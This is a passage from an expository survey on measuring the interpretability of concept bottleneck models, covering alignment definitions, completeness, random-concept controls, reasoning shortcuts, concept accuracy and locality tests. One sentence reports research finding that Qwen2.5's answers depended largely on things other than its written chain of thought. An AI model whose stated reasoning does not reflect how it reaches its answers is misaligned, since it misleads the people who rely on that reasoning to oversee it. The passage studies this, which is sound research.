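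They also point to a way of measuring the failure, taken from earlier work on disentanglement. For each value of a concept, one finds the largest shift in the average score that the other concepts can cause, then averages these shifts over the values. When $c_1$ is absent, setting $c_2$ either way shifts the average score of 0.25 by 0.15. When $c_1$ is present, setting $c_2$ makes no difference. The result is 0.075, while an aligned score would get zero.

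This measures detection and meaning, and its formula doesn't include a task. It doesn't measure use, because it leaves out the head. It also requires examples in which one concept changes and the others don't, with labels that reflect how this particular reader uses the words. Marconato and colleagues consider crowdworkers impractical for fields such as medical diagnosis and warn that labels from online resources or language models may mix several meanings.

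They found no existing metric suited to concepts that affect each other, such as the temperature and colour of a piece of metal. When several scores jointly encode several concepts, as when a model describes a position in polar coordinates, they replace D2 with a requirement that the person can simulate the translation. They suggest testing this with user studies, so applying the definition in this case requires an experiment.

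One could still measure a bird model against a birdwatcher's vocabulary and a knee model against a radiologist's, then compare the results to see which model better preserves the meanings its own reader attaches to the words. Marconato and colleagues do not claim that this would show which model is more interpretable. An inattentive or overloaded reader can misunderstand perfectly aligned concepts, and slight misalignment may do no harm. They call the largest acceptable misalignment "application-specific", so a value of 0.075 could be acceptable for birds but not for knees.

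### Can the user reproduce the model's answers?

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, start from the user's reasoning instead. They represent it as a function $h$, and they assume a translation $\tau$ between the model's terms and the user's. A model $m$ is interpretable to that user if, for every input $x$,

$$\tau\big(m(x)\big) = h\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

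The left side means running the model and translating its answer. The right side means translating the input and working out the answer oneself. If the two answers always match, the user can reproduce everything the model does.

Barbiero and colleagues draw some surprising consequences. Any function is interpretable in principle, because some $h$ and $\tau$ will satisfy the equation. Interpretability is relative to the user, and it comes in degrees, because the equation may hold for only some inputs. An obvious score would be the share of inputs for which it holds, but checking them all is hopeless. An image of 100 black-or-white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $10^{30}$. (They write that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. It doesn't come close, but it is still far too many to check.)

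Concepts make the check feasible if they retain everything in the image that matters for the label and the translation preserves which objects each word applies to. One check then covers every image with the same concept values, so ten two-valued concepts require only 1,024 checks.

The OR model passes this test. If $\tau$ rounds the scores and $h$ is the OR rule, the two routes agree on all four inputs. They disagree only when a user edits a score, and edited scores are not inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the general mistake in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, in their discussion of language models. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they insist that evidence that two things go together cannot establish what happens when somebody changes one of them. The equation compares answers only when the scores are unedited, so it cannot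 guarantee what happens when a user corrects one.

Barbiero and colleagues later concluded, in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), that a user's ability to predict the output is essential but not enough. They now define an interpretable model as one with four symmetries, meaning properties that stay the same under a given kind of transformation. The user must still be able to reproduce the model's answers, but the model must also compress the input without losing what matters for the task, its concepts must mean the same as the user's, and its structure must belong to a class that the user can reason about.

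They illustrate the last requirement with a model of "exactly one of two concepts is present":

$$P(Y=1) = \sigma\big(\alpha(x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2) + \beta\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A student who thinks only in weighted sums cannot reproduce it. If each concept alone raises the probability, a weighted sum will raise it further when both are present, whereas the model lowers it again. A researcher who can add a term such as $\max\{0,\, x_1+x_2-1\}$, which is zero unless both concepts are present, can reproduce the model exactly. The same model on the same task is therefore interpretable to the researcher and not to the student.

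### Turning symmetries into scores

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) come closest to a usable measure in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They assume a user with a fixed vocabulary, a way of assigning values to its words, and limited time, and they derive three requirements. Each requirement has a penalty that is zero when the model meets it.

The first concerns meaning. Whenever the user judges that a concept has increased, the model's score for it must increase too:

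$$\mathbb{1}\big[\Delta c^{\text{user}} > 0\big]\cdot \gamma\big(\Delta c^{\text{model}}\big) = 0$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from one example to another and $\gamma$ is zero for any positive change. Another requirement is that the output cannot change unless a concept does. The penalty for this is

$$1 - \frac{\lVert Q_c^{\top} Q_f \rVert_F^2}{\operatorname{rank}(\nabla f)}$$

where $Q_c$ holds the independent directions in which small changes to the model's internal representation of an input alter the concepts, and $Q_f$ holds those that alter the output. If there is one concept and its direction is at 45 degrees to the output's, the penalty is 0.5. If the two directions coincide it is 0, and at right angles it is 1. The remaining requirement restricts the head to functions that the user can handle. For a user who thinks in straight lines, the penalty is the size of the head's second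 derivative.

These scores apply to different kinds of systems. Barbiero and colleagues computed the dependency penalty for chain-of-thought explanations, the reasoning steps a language model writes out with its answer. The penalty stayed above 0.8 for Qwen2.5, so the output depended largely on things other than the written reasoning. They also tested Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 supervised concepts built in. Its penalty fell below 0.1 once they counted the 500 or so most active concepts.

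The penalty measures only one property, so it does not provide a ranking across systems. Adding a concept can never raise the penalty, because the concepts then cover at least as many directions as before. A developer can therefore improve the score by lengthening the vocabulary, which may make the explanation harder to read. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that 500 concepts are difficult for a person to inspect.

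The OR model, moreover, meets all three requirements as written. Going from any case without $c_1$ to any case with it raises the score from 0.1 or 0.4 to 0.9, so the order is right. The move from 0.1 to 0.4 costs nothing, because the user sees no change in $c_1$ and the formula penalises the model only when she does. The label depends on the scores alone, and the head is a single cut-off, a type of function that Barbiero and colleagues list as tractable. D1 in the alignment definition catches the leak that this stricter-looking set of conditions lets through. (In their own language models, they guard against leakage separately, by training the head on the true concepts.)

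They also compare dozens of methods in a table that names no task. In it, the ordinary CBM meets the dependency and structure requirements, and the CEM meets neither. The table helps show what an architecture guarantees, but a tick for a whole family of models can mislead. The knee model, for example, is a CBM, but its neural-network head would fail the structural requirement in the paper on symmetries, because that requirement excludes heads of arbitrary form.

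### What Doshi-Velez and Kim would still dispute

Some of the disagreement is only about the word "general". Barbiero and colleagues use it to describe their formula before the blank is filled in. Doshi-Velez and Kim doubt that one ranking could serve everyone, but they mean the values that result after someone fills in the blank. Barbiero and colleagues cite them for the view that interpretability is inherently subjective, and compare changing their own assumptions about the user to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different geometry. Nobody in this debate believes that a model has a degree of interpretability independent of its user.

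Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can describe the user formally and accurately enough for a calculation to replace an experiment. *The Standard Interpretable Model* treats a rule with a thousand conditions as too long for any human. That is surely right, but we can't tell from the mathematics whether the limit for a tired radiologist is five conditions or fifty. Doshi-Velez and Kim would want to test people before trusting the calculated number, and the experiments in *The Standard Interpretable Model* measure how models behave rather than what readers understand. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar gap in research on language models, where a method can succeed in local tests and then fail in deployment because the tests addressed a different question from the one the claim implied.

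The other open question is whether specifying the user is enough. Suppose a radiologist audits the knee model on Monday and uses it for a patient on Tuesday. Her vocabulary and way of reasoning are the same on both days, so a definition that depends only on her must give the same result. Doshi-Velez and Kim would expect the model to serve her better for one task than for the other. The experiment by Nofshin and colleagues supports their view, because different explanations worked best on different tasks for similar groups of people.

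Supporters of the formal definitions can reply that the user's vocabulary and reasoning should change with the task. Marconato and colleagues allow the vocabulary to depend on it, and Barbiero and colleagues describe the structural requirement as "explicitly user-centric and task-specific". This answers the objection, but anyone who wants a value must then specify the task as well as the user. They have to say what the explanation is for, as Doshi-Velez and Kim originally asked.

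## What does task accuracy show about the explanation?

Without a specified user and task, researchers use substitute metrics that a program can compute for any model. The most familiar is task accuracy, which ignores how the model reached its answers. It is still worth reporting for interpretable models because ordinary neural networks had overtaken the early concept-based models in accuracy, which left the impression that using concepts meant accepting worse predictions. Koh and colleagues set out to measure the difference in accuracy.

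### The price of the bottleneck

One study compared three CBMs with a standard network that ignored the concepts. It also included a multitask network, which learned to predict the concepts alongside the answer but did not compute the answer from them.

| Model | Knee error (grades) | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
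| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bird error is the share of pictures assigned to the wrong species. The knee error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and true grades on a scale from 0 to 3, so 0.441 does not mean that 44% of the grades were wrong.

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential CBM needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. On the bird task, the joint CBM was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard network, and the other two CBMs were more than 6 points less accurate. The joint model's advantage over the other two is not clear evidence of better explanations, because it may have gained accuracy by changing what its scores mean.

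The loss in accuracy also depends on which network the CBM is compared with. Unlike the standard network, the multitask network was trained on the concept labels. The joint CBM's loss on the bird data rises to 3.7 points when it is compared with the multitask network.

A change in the test pictures can even reverse the result. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared against one kind of background during training. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds among the species. The standard network got 62.7% of the pictures wrong, against 48.2% for the joint and independent CBMs. An attribute such as a black wing occurs in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor clue to the attribute. The CBMs apparently relied less on the background.

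Those figures are from 2020. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) start from a trained black-box network and extract its recurring patterns of activation. The language model GPT-4.1 names each pattern from example images and labels up to about 1,000 images for it, and they train a new bottleneck on those labels. To keep the explanations short, they count the concepts needed to make up 95% of the total contribution to the class's score, for each image and class, and hold the average at five.

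| Task | Black box | Bottleneck, about five concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 76.67% | 73.70% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2018) | 79.37% | 72.75% |
| General photographs (ImageNet) | 76.15% | 72.18% |

Under the same limit, the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues reached only 58.08% on the birds. How much accuracy a model loses by keeping its explanations short therefore depends heavily on which concepts are chosen and how the model learns them.

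### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this kind of comparison into a score. They wanted to know whether a set of concepts found inside a trained network $f$ was enough to recover its predictions. They split the network into a first part, which turns the input into activations, and a second part $h$, which turns activations into a label. They then compute the concept scores $v_c(x)$, train a function $g$ to map these scores back to activations, and let $h$ finish the job. Completeness is

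$$\eta_f = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}$$

where $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing and $\sup_g$ means that $g$ is as good as possible. The score is 0 if the concepts allow nothing better than a guess and 1 if they allow the original network's accuracy.

Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts. In an example by Yeh and colleagues, ten independent concepts are each present half the time, and the model answers 1 when an odd number of them are present. All ten together have a completeness of 1, but any nine have a completeness of 0 because the one left out can always flip the answer.

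PyC Team's *Quantitative metrics in concept interpretability*, a chapter of an online textbook, measures completeness more simply, by dividing the CBM's task performance by the black box's. In its example, a model decides whether a car should cross a junction, using concepts such as a green light and an approaching ambulance. The CBM scores 94.67% and the black box 97.58%, so completeness is about 97%.

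That figure is slightly too high because it doesn't account for guessing. The two percentages are areas under the ROC curve, not accuracies. Each is the probability that the model gives a random "cross" picture a higher score than a random "stop" picture, so guessing would get 50%. Subtracting this from both numbers, as Yeh's formula does for accuracy, lowers completeness to about 94%. But the comparison also put the CBM at a disadvantage, because it had to predict the concept values, while the black box received the true values along with each test picture.

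A high ratio leaves open what the scores mean. PyC Team warn that people may find the concepts hard to understand even when completeness is high. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* makes the problem visible by working out the main term of Yeh's score for a single two-valued concept $c$ and a two-valued prediction $h$, as *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows:

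$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell=\pm 1} \big|\mathbb{E}[h(x)\mid c(x)=\ell]\big|\cdot P(c(x)=\ell)$$

Swapping the names "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" doesn't change the score because of the absolute value. The OR model, whose score for $c_1$ also signals $c_2$, has a completeness of 100%.

The bird results show the same weakness in trained models. By the simple ratio, the joint CBM has a completeness of 97% and the independent one 92%. Both use the same 112 attributes, so the difference cannot come from the list of concepts. PyC Team offer a variant that tests the list by giving the head the true concept values instead of the predicted ones. But a high score on this variant is still easy to get when the bird attributes are labelled by species, because the true attributes identify the species unless two species share all 112.

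### Bottlenecks made of random words

A classifier can be as accurate with nonsense concepts as with meaningful ones if it has enough of them. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this on the bird task in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. They used CLIP to score each picture against a list of phrases, then trained a linear classifier on the scores. One list held attributes from GPT-3, and another held random strings of one to five English words. With 512 phrases, the random strings did as well as the attributes. Accuracy with the random strings fell only a little at 256 phrases, but sharply at 64.

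Suppose a network represents a picture by two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and two meaningless concepts have the scores $s_1 = 2z_1 + z_2$ and $s_2 = z_1 - z_2$. A classifier that needs $z_1 + z_2$ can compute it as $(2s_1 - s_2)/3$, whatever the concepts are called. With enough different mixtures, the classifier can recover and use the original representation.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version. Take a representation of $d$ numbers, $k$ concepts with random weights, and any linear classifier with weights $w$. A linear head on the concepts can copy that classifier with an expected squared error of at most

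$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ for } k \ge d$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the representation in any direction. The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added, and once there are as many as there are numbers in the representation, an untrained bottleneck loses nothing.

They therefore proposed comparing models at a fixed number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class in the head:

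$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{W_{ij} \neq 0\}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $W_{ij}$ the weight of concept $j$ for class $i$. At an NEC of 5, a person can look at every concept behind a class. The limit should also leave a random bottleneck too few mixtures to work with. Their bird results at this setting include an untrained bottleneck as a control:

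| Bottleneck | On CLIP's representation | On a ResNet-18's |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 25.37% | 68.91% |
| Label-free CBM | 31.35% | 53.51% |
| VLG-CBM | 60.38% | 75.79% |

The five-concept limit works roughly as intended with CLIP, but with the ResNet-18, random concepts beat the label-free CBM's named concepts by 15 points. This is probably because the ResNet-18 had already learned to tell the species apart, so almost any mixture of its activations helps to identify them. Judging concepts by their accuracy at five concepts therefore requires a comparison with random concepts on the same network.

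Even VLG-CBM's lead is suspect. A language model lists features for each species, and an object detector looks for them only in pictures of that species. De Santis and colleagues replaced the features with random words and still got close to the black box's accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction. If the training labels mark a word as present only in pictures of crows, the word is little more than another name for "crow". When the detector looked for every concept in every picture, accuracy dropped substantially, and the real concepts did only slightly better than the random words when each prediction used few concepts.

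### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Even when the concept names are sensible, a model can classify images accurately while getting many of the concepts wrong. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that a bottleneck built on CLIP's scores identified 75.84% of the birds correctly with a concept accuracy of 24.43%. On a set of animal pictures, it identified 90.14% correctly with a concept accuracy of 49.02%.

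A model can reach high task accuracy with the wrong concepts by learning a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define this as a solution that fits the training labels as well as possible but whose concepts differ from the true ones. They imagine a self-driving car with a fixed rule to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If the encoder reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops every time. The mistake becomes dangerous when a developer reuses the encoder in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance might not stop for pedestrians.

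In that example the rule is given. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that also learn the head, as a CBM does. In one task, the model predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The intended concepts are the digits 0 to 9. Suppose every training pair is even–even, odd–odd or odd–even. The encoder could output 1 for any odd digit and 0 for any even one, and the head could subtract the second output from the first and answer "odd" only when the result is 1.

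| Digits shown | Concept scores | First minus second | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | even | yes |
| 7 and 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | even | yes |
| 7 and 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | odd | yes |
| 4 and 7 (not in training) | 0, 1 | −1 | even | no |

Task accuracy is 100% on every type of pair in the training data. But for the pair 7 and 4, the model's explanation would be that the digits are 1 and 0 and their difference is 1. Both the concepts and the rule are wrong, and no test on those types would reveal it. The model fails on every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second, a type missing from the training data.

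A model can go wrong in many more ways when it learns the head. For digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it. A CBM trained without concept labels on the three types of pair behaved much like the table. Its F1 score for the labels (which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1) was 0.99 on familiar types and 0.01 on the missing one.

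More varied data would rule out this solution, but it does not always help. Marconato and colleagues also considered a task with three concepts, each present or absent, where the label is whether an odd number are present. An encoder can put the answer in the first score and 0 in the other two, and the predicted label will be right in all eight cases. The researchers trained three kinds of model on all eight cases, with the rule given. They kept 30 highly accurate models of each kind, all of which had learned a shortcut. When they forced each score to depend only on its own concept, none of the models learned a shortcut.

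Most of these models were trained without concept labels, unlike the CBMs of Koh and colleagues, so the failure rates do not apply directly to those CBMs. Labels do improve the concepts. On real driving scenes, Marconato and colleagues trained a model to choose actions from 21 concepts under fixed safety rules. Without concept labels, the model's F1 scores were 71.4 out of 100 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. With labels, they were 68.2 and 60.5. Choosing between these two models by task performance would therefore mean taking the one with much worse concepts.

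However, concept labels do not guarantee that the head learns the right rule. In the digit task with the missing type of pair, a CBM with full concept labels scored 0.97 on familiar types but only 0.40 on the missing one. The model scored 0.97 on both only when the researchers also trained the head directly on true digits and their labels.

### Detection, meaning and use

Task accuracy can be evidence that a model detects the concepts when it could not answer correctly without detecting them. To give the exact sum of two digits, a model that processes each picture separately with the same encoder has to tell all the digits apart. If it treated 3 and 5 as the same concept, it would give the same answer for 3 + 0 and 5 + 0. On this task, the CBM that Bortolotti and colleagues trained without concept labels scored 0.98 for the sums and 0.99 for the digits, once they had matched its unnamed concepts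 to the digits. The knee task is far less restrictive because ten graded findings lead to only four severity grades. Many different sets of findings share a grade, so a correct grade does not show which set the model detected.

The accuracy margin over a random control with the same network and number of concepts is the useful number for judging whether the concepts are meaningful. The model of De Santis and colleagues was more accurate than its random-word version when three to five concepts explained a prediction, but the two were similar from about ten concepts upwards. A clear margin shows that the concepts' training labels contributed something that random words did not. Each score may still carry information beyond the concept it is named for, and De Santis and colleagues conclude that limiting the number of concepts does not eliminate this leakage.

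Task accuracy is relevant to an explanation's use only if it was measured on the computation that the user sees. Many displays show only the five largest contributions. To test the effect of leaving out the rest, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each species in the bird dataset. The label-free CBM changed its answer on 49.21% of the pictures, and another model, LaBo, on 81.40%. VLG-CBM, which they had trained to use about five concepts per species, changed its answer on 0.12%. For the first two models, the reported accuracy was therefore measured on a much larger calculation than the one displayed.

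## Does high concept accuracy mean that the model has learned the concept?

Concept accuracy seems a better guide to an explanation than task accuracy because it checks the concepts themselves. Koh and colleagues justified it by arguing that correcting a concept score (an intervention) makes sense only if the score lines up with the true concept. A model that predicted every concept correctly on all possible inputs would meet this condition. A model with low concept accuracy might not, so they would not expect interventions on it to mean much. In practice, researchers can only check a held-out sample. Koh and colleagues conceded in a footnote that this sample may be skewed, so that a model relying on spurious correlations still scores well.

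Koh and colleagues' bird models got between 3.1% and 3.4% of the concepts wrong. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the concepts from an ordinary network's activations, got 9.3% wrong. On the knee task, the error was about 0.53 for the independent and sequential CBMs, 0.54 for the joint CBM and 0.68 for the best probe. Koh and colleagues had rescaled the grades for each finding to a standard deviation of 1, so a model that always predicts the average grade would have an error of about 1. Squaring 0.53 gives 0.28, which means that the predicted findings did not account for more than a quarter of the variation in the radiologists' grades.

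### Four wrong concepts per bird

An error of 0.034 over 112 concepts means an average of 3.8 wrong concepts per bird. If errors were independent, only about 2% of birds would have all 112 concepts predicted correctly ($0.966^{112} \approx 0.02$).

The errors are probably not independent, and the average doesn't show how they are distributed. Every bird could have about four errors, or five birds out of six could have a perfect list while the sixth has 23 errors. One would expect the second pattern from a model that recognises the species, fills in the attributes that go with it, and occasionally picks the wrong species.

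Nor does the average show which concepts are wrong. Four errors may be harmless if they concern attributes that the head hardly uses, but even one can change the answer if it separates two similar species. The test with shuffled backgrounds shows how far apart the two kinds of error can be:

| Model | Concept error, original photographs | Concept error, shuffled backgrounds | Wrong concepts per bird, shuffled | Task error, shuffled |
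|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 3.1% | 6.9% | 7.7 | 48.2% |
| Sequential CBM | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.1 | 49.6% |
| Independent CBM | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.1 | 48.2% |

These models misidentified about half the birds despite a concept accuracy of about 93%, so their poor performance on the task could not be guessed from concept accuracy alone. The two columns of concept errors come from models trained on different pictures, so the increase is not due only to moving the same model to new backgrounds.

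### Rare concepts and the majority baseline

Most of the bird attributes are absent from most birds. For an attribute that only ten of the 200 species have, a model that always predicts "absent" is right about 95% of the time without using the picture. This accuracy is the majority baseline, and a concept accuracy of 95% is impressive only if the baseline is much lower.

To discourage this strategy, Koh and colleagues gave more weight in training to the rarer answer for each concept. The imbalance between answers averaged about 1 to 9 but varied by concept, so the average does not give an exact baseline for the whole set.

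The F1 score deals with the problem by ignoring correct "absent" answers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of present concepts that the model found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. Suppose a bird has 20 of the 112 attributes. A model that answers "absent" throughout has an accuracy of 82% and an F1 of 0. A model that finds 18, misses two and adds two that the bird lacks has an accuracy of 96% and an F1 of 0.90. In the comparison with linear probes, the bottleneck's lead on the birds was 6 points of accuracy but 15 points of F1 (0.92 against 0.77).

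The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is another common choice, because a model that gives every picture the same score gets 0.5, however rare the concept is.

A developer can also drop rare concepts. Koh and colleagues removed eight knee findings, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, which left too few positive examples to learn from. That was sensible for training, but it means the reported concept error covers only the findings common enough to learn.

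### What the labels record

F1 and AUC correct for how rare a concept is, but they rely on the same labels as accuracy. A model that recognises every species and looks up its attributes would therefore also get a perfect F1. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that species-level labels are approximate, because males, females and young birds of one species can look different.

A model's agreement with the species-level labels can differ considerably from its agreement with the original labels, because the two sets conflict on about 18% of the image–concept pairs that Saralajew and colleagues compared. If they conflict equally often on the test images, a model that disagrees with the species-level labels on 3.4% of pairs must disagree with the original labels on between 15% and 21%. Some of those disagreements come from crowdworkers' mistakes, so the model's true error rate is unknown.

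*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of such labels with pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. One version used random cards, and another used hands that were balanced but still varied. The last version imitated the bird labels by using one fixed set of cards for each of six hands. The straight flush, for instance, was always the two, three and four of hearts.

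Furby and colleagues checked what each concept score depended on by tracing it back through the network and dividing the credit for it among the regions of the picture.

| Training pictures | Concept accuracy | Main evidence for a card's score |
|---|---|---|
| Random cards | 99.93% | Symbols on that card |
| Varied poker hands | 99.91% | Symbols on that card |
| One fixed set per hand | 99.99% | For most cards, not specifically that card |

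Concept accuracy was highest where detection was worst. In the fixed version, the two and the four of hearts always appear together, so the model can't learn from the training data which pixels belong to which name. The four of clubs appears in two hands with different cards, and it was one of the few cards whose score depended on the right part of the picture. With varied cards, between 70% and 80% of the positive evidence typically lay on the named card, compared with the third expected if the model spread it evenly.

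Except for joint-space narrowing, only one radiologist graded each knee finding, and many of the zero labels stand for findings that nobody assessed. A model can match those zeros by recognising that a knee was too healthy to be graded.

Some concept labels come from software, which adds another step between the label and the concept. For CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest x-rays, a program extracted the training labels from radiologists' written reports. Furby and colleagues followed a common convention that counts a concept as "present" if the report mentions it with uncertainty and "absent" if the report doesn't mention it. A model trained on these labels learns partly what doctors chose to write down. But eight radiologists labelled the test set, so the model's concept accuracy of 75% measures agreement with human judgement.

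Label-free CBMs often have no such check. If CLIP supplies the labels for both training and testing, concept accuracy measures agreement with CLIP. Furby and colleagues cite a published example where the concept "long tail with white stripes" was assigned to a bird whose tail isn't visible. A model that copied this label would be scored as correct. Accuracy measured against human labels can be very different. The CLIP-based bird model named most species correctly, but its concept accuracy against human labels was only about 24%.

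### Does the score depend on the right part of the picture?

A model can label a concept correctly using the wrong evidence, so several groups have tested directly what evidence models use. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) uses saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it influenced an output. Its main method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a meaningless image such as random noise, gradually changes it into the real one, and adds up how sensitive the concept score is to each pixel along the way.

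In pictures where the models had predicted the displayed concepts correctly, the saliency map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and three saliency methods all failed to highlight the leg for "leg colour". This happened in both the independent and the joint CBM. The independent CBM's encoder is trained without the species-label loss, so that loss cannot explain the failure. The species-level concept labels are a more likely cause.

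*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps. In some of them, the eye was especially important for unrelated concepts, and the models could make predictions about a part, such as the bill, when it was not visible.

This evidence is suggestive but limited, because it consists of a few pictures judged by eye, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves doubted that existing saliency methods were suited to this purpose. A saliency map can also be broad for a good reason, since judging whether a bill is shorter than the head requires looking at both.

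Changing the picture and measuring what happens to the score avoids some of these problems. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine it. They cover that region and record how far the concept's score moves, then do the same with the region of an unrelated concept. For concept $j$ in picture $x$, the two quantities are

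$$\big|g_j(M(x,j)) - g_j(x)\big| \quad\text{and}\quad \big|g_j(M(x,j')) - g_j(x)\big|$$

where $M(x,j)$ is the picture with the region of $j$ covered, and $j'$ is a concept whose region does not overlap with it. If the model detects the concept from its own evidence, the first number should be large and the second small. They averaged both over concepts:

| Pictures | Model | Change after covering the concept's own region | Change after covering an unrelated region |
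|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds (CUB) | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds (CUB) | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Triangles and squares | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Triangles and squares | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |

On the bird pictures, covering a body part changed the model's predictions of that part's concepts hardly more than covering a different part did. In one picture, the model still predicted the tail colour when a black patch hid the tail. The result was similar when the patch was the average colour of the training pictures.

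The difference for the ordinary CBM is clearer in the everyday scenes, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. The last two rows come from artificial pictures in which the shape at each position is independent of the others. Both models had perfect accuracy on these pictures, but only the ordinary CBM depended mainly on the right shape.

Another of their tests gives the opposite ranking. It looks for the most damaging change to the pixels outside a concept's region:

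$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'}\ \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|$$

where $x'$ must match $x$ inside the region of concept $j$. On the artificial pictures, the ordinary CBM got the worst possible score of 1.0, while the CEM got 0.72. So the model that had passed the covering test could be made to reverse a concept completely by changes elsewhere in the picture. The tests disagree because they ask different questions. Neural networks in general are vulnerable to changes designed to fool them, and such a change shows what could move a score, not what usually does. For judging an ordinary explanation, the covering test is more relevant. Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs partly because of the adversarial result, but the covering test gives little reason to think that CEMs detect concepts any better.

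They also explain how a model can reach high concept accuracy without looking at the concept. Suppose it already knows some of the other concepts, and $s$ facts about them each point to the value of concept $j$ with a reliability of at least $1-\alpha$. If each fact holds in at least a share $\beta$ of pictures, a predictor that uses only those facts can have an error of at most

$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

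The last term is the chance that none of the clues is available, assuming they occur independently. With $\alpha = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.5$ and five clues, the bound is about 0.05. A model could then predict tail colour from the rest of the bird with 95% accuracy.

### Are the concepts in the explanation really there?

Average concept accuracy counts every concept equally, but a user sees only the few that contributed most to the answer. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) therefore tests those few, using a post-hoc CBM on the bird data. A post-hoc CBM takes a trained network and, for each concept, learns a direction in the network's activations from roughly a hundred pictures with the concept and a hundred without.

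For each picture, they multiply every concept's score by the concept's weight for the predicted species and rank the concepts by the product. The concept existence metric is the share of the top $l$ concepts that the labels mark as present.

| Ranking | Top concept | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| By score alone | 84.3% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| By contribution (score × weight) | 49.3% | 44.3% | 41.2% |

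The concepts with the highest scores are usually present in the picture, but the ones that contribute most to the model's answer are absent about half the time. Even when the model identified the species correctly, the concept that contributed most was present in only 55% of pictures. For one picture of an American redstart, the five most important concepts included both "white throat" and "black throat".

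This metric can be too strict. When a concept has a negative score and a negative weight, its absence counts towards the predicted class. For example, the lack of a white throat is evidence for a species with a black throat. The metric counts such cases as failures. But a display that lists "white throat" without the sign would still mislead the reader, so the low figures point to a real problem with the display even if they exaggerate the faults in the model.

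Aysel and colleagues then test whether the model locates each concept that is present correctly. They combine the network's feature maps according to the concept's direction to make a heatmap, and check whether the heatmap's most active area contains the centre of the relevant body part. They could match 89 of the 112 concepts to a body part.

| Share of the picture counted as active | Centre of the part inside it, for the top concept |
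|---|---|
| One twelfth (8.3%) | 13.3% |
| One quarter (25%) | 33.4% |
| One half (50%) | 59.0% |

The chance that a randomly placed area would contain a random point is about equal to the share of the picture the area covers, so these results are only slightly better than chance. Photographers also tend to put the bird near the middle, so an area fixed at the centre might do just as well.

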